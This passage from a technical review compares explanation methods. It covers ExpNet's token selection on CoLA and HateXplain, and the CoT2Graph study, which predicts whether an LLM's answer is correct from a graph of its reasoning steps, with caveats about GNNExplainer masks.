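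The cutoffs probably account for part of ExpNet's advantage. Mihaila let the older methods select a fixed number of tokens per text, while ExpNet can select a different number for each text. The fixed number for CoLA was 15, which can be nearly every token in a short sentence, and the 12 methods all scored between 0.323 and 0.356 despite working very differently. On AUROC, which needs no cutoff, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

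Mihaila chose these scores, which measure plausibility, arguing that removal tests have too many problems. But ExpNet is trained to select the words that an annotator would choose, so even if BERT reaches the right answer through a shortcut, ExpNet learns to highlight the annotator's reasons.

### Explaining a judge of reasoning traces

The recent system CoT2Graph has attention weights but uses a learned mask to explain its predictions. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. CoT2Graph turns each trace into a graph with a node for each step. A second language model identifies which earlier steps each step depends on, in what way and how strongly. A GATv2 classifier then predicts whether the final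 answer is correct from the graph's structure, without the text of the steps.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the classifier was right for 64.8% to 70.5% of traces, depending on which of three language models had written them. A baseline using trace length was right for 57.6% to 65.9%. Banfi and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among five answers to each question in another test, MMLU-Pro, which raised accuracy from an average of 43.2% to 54.5%.

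To find out which steps the classifier relied on, they applied GNNExplainer with a mask over the nodes and divided each step's score by the average for its trace. In traces the classifier correctly judged right, the most important steps were in the first 20% to 25%, where the language model usually plans its approach. In traces it correctly judged wrong, importance shifted to the middle, and steps that combine many earlier ones scored highly.

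Banfi and colleagues state that "these attributions explain the GNN predictor, not the LLM", and that the pattern doesn't show the middle steps cause the errors. The classifier doesn't receive the language model's internal computations, and even the edges are another model's estimate of how the written steps depend on each other. The language model could have made its mistake in an early step, and the classifier could be detecting it from the tangled structure of the later steps.

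The mask also needs testing. GNNExplainer fits a separate mask to each trace, the procedure that produced hindsight bias in the edge-counting task. Averaging over many traces reduces random differences between masks, but not a bias they all share. GATv2's attention weights would avoid this bias because the model computes them before it outputs a verdict, but they would need the same removal tests before anyone could treat them as a better explanation.
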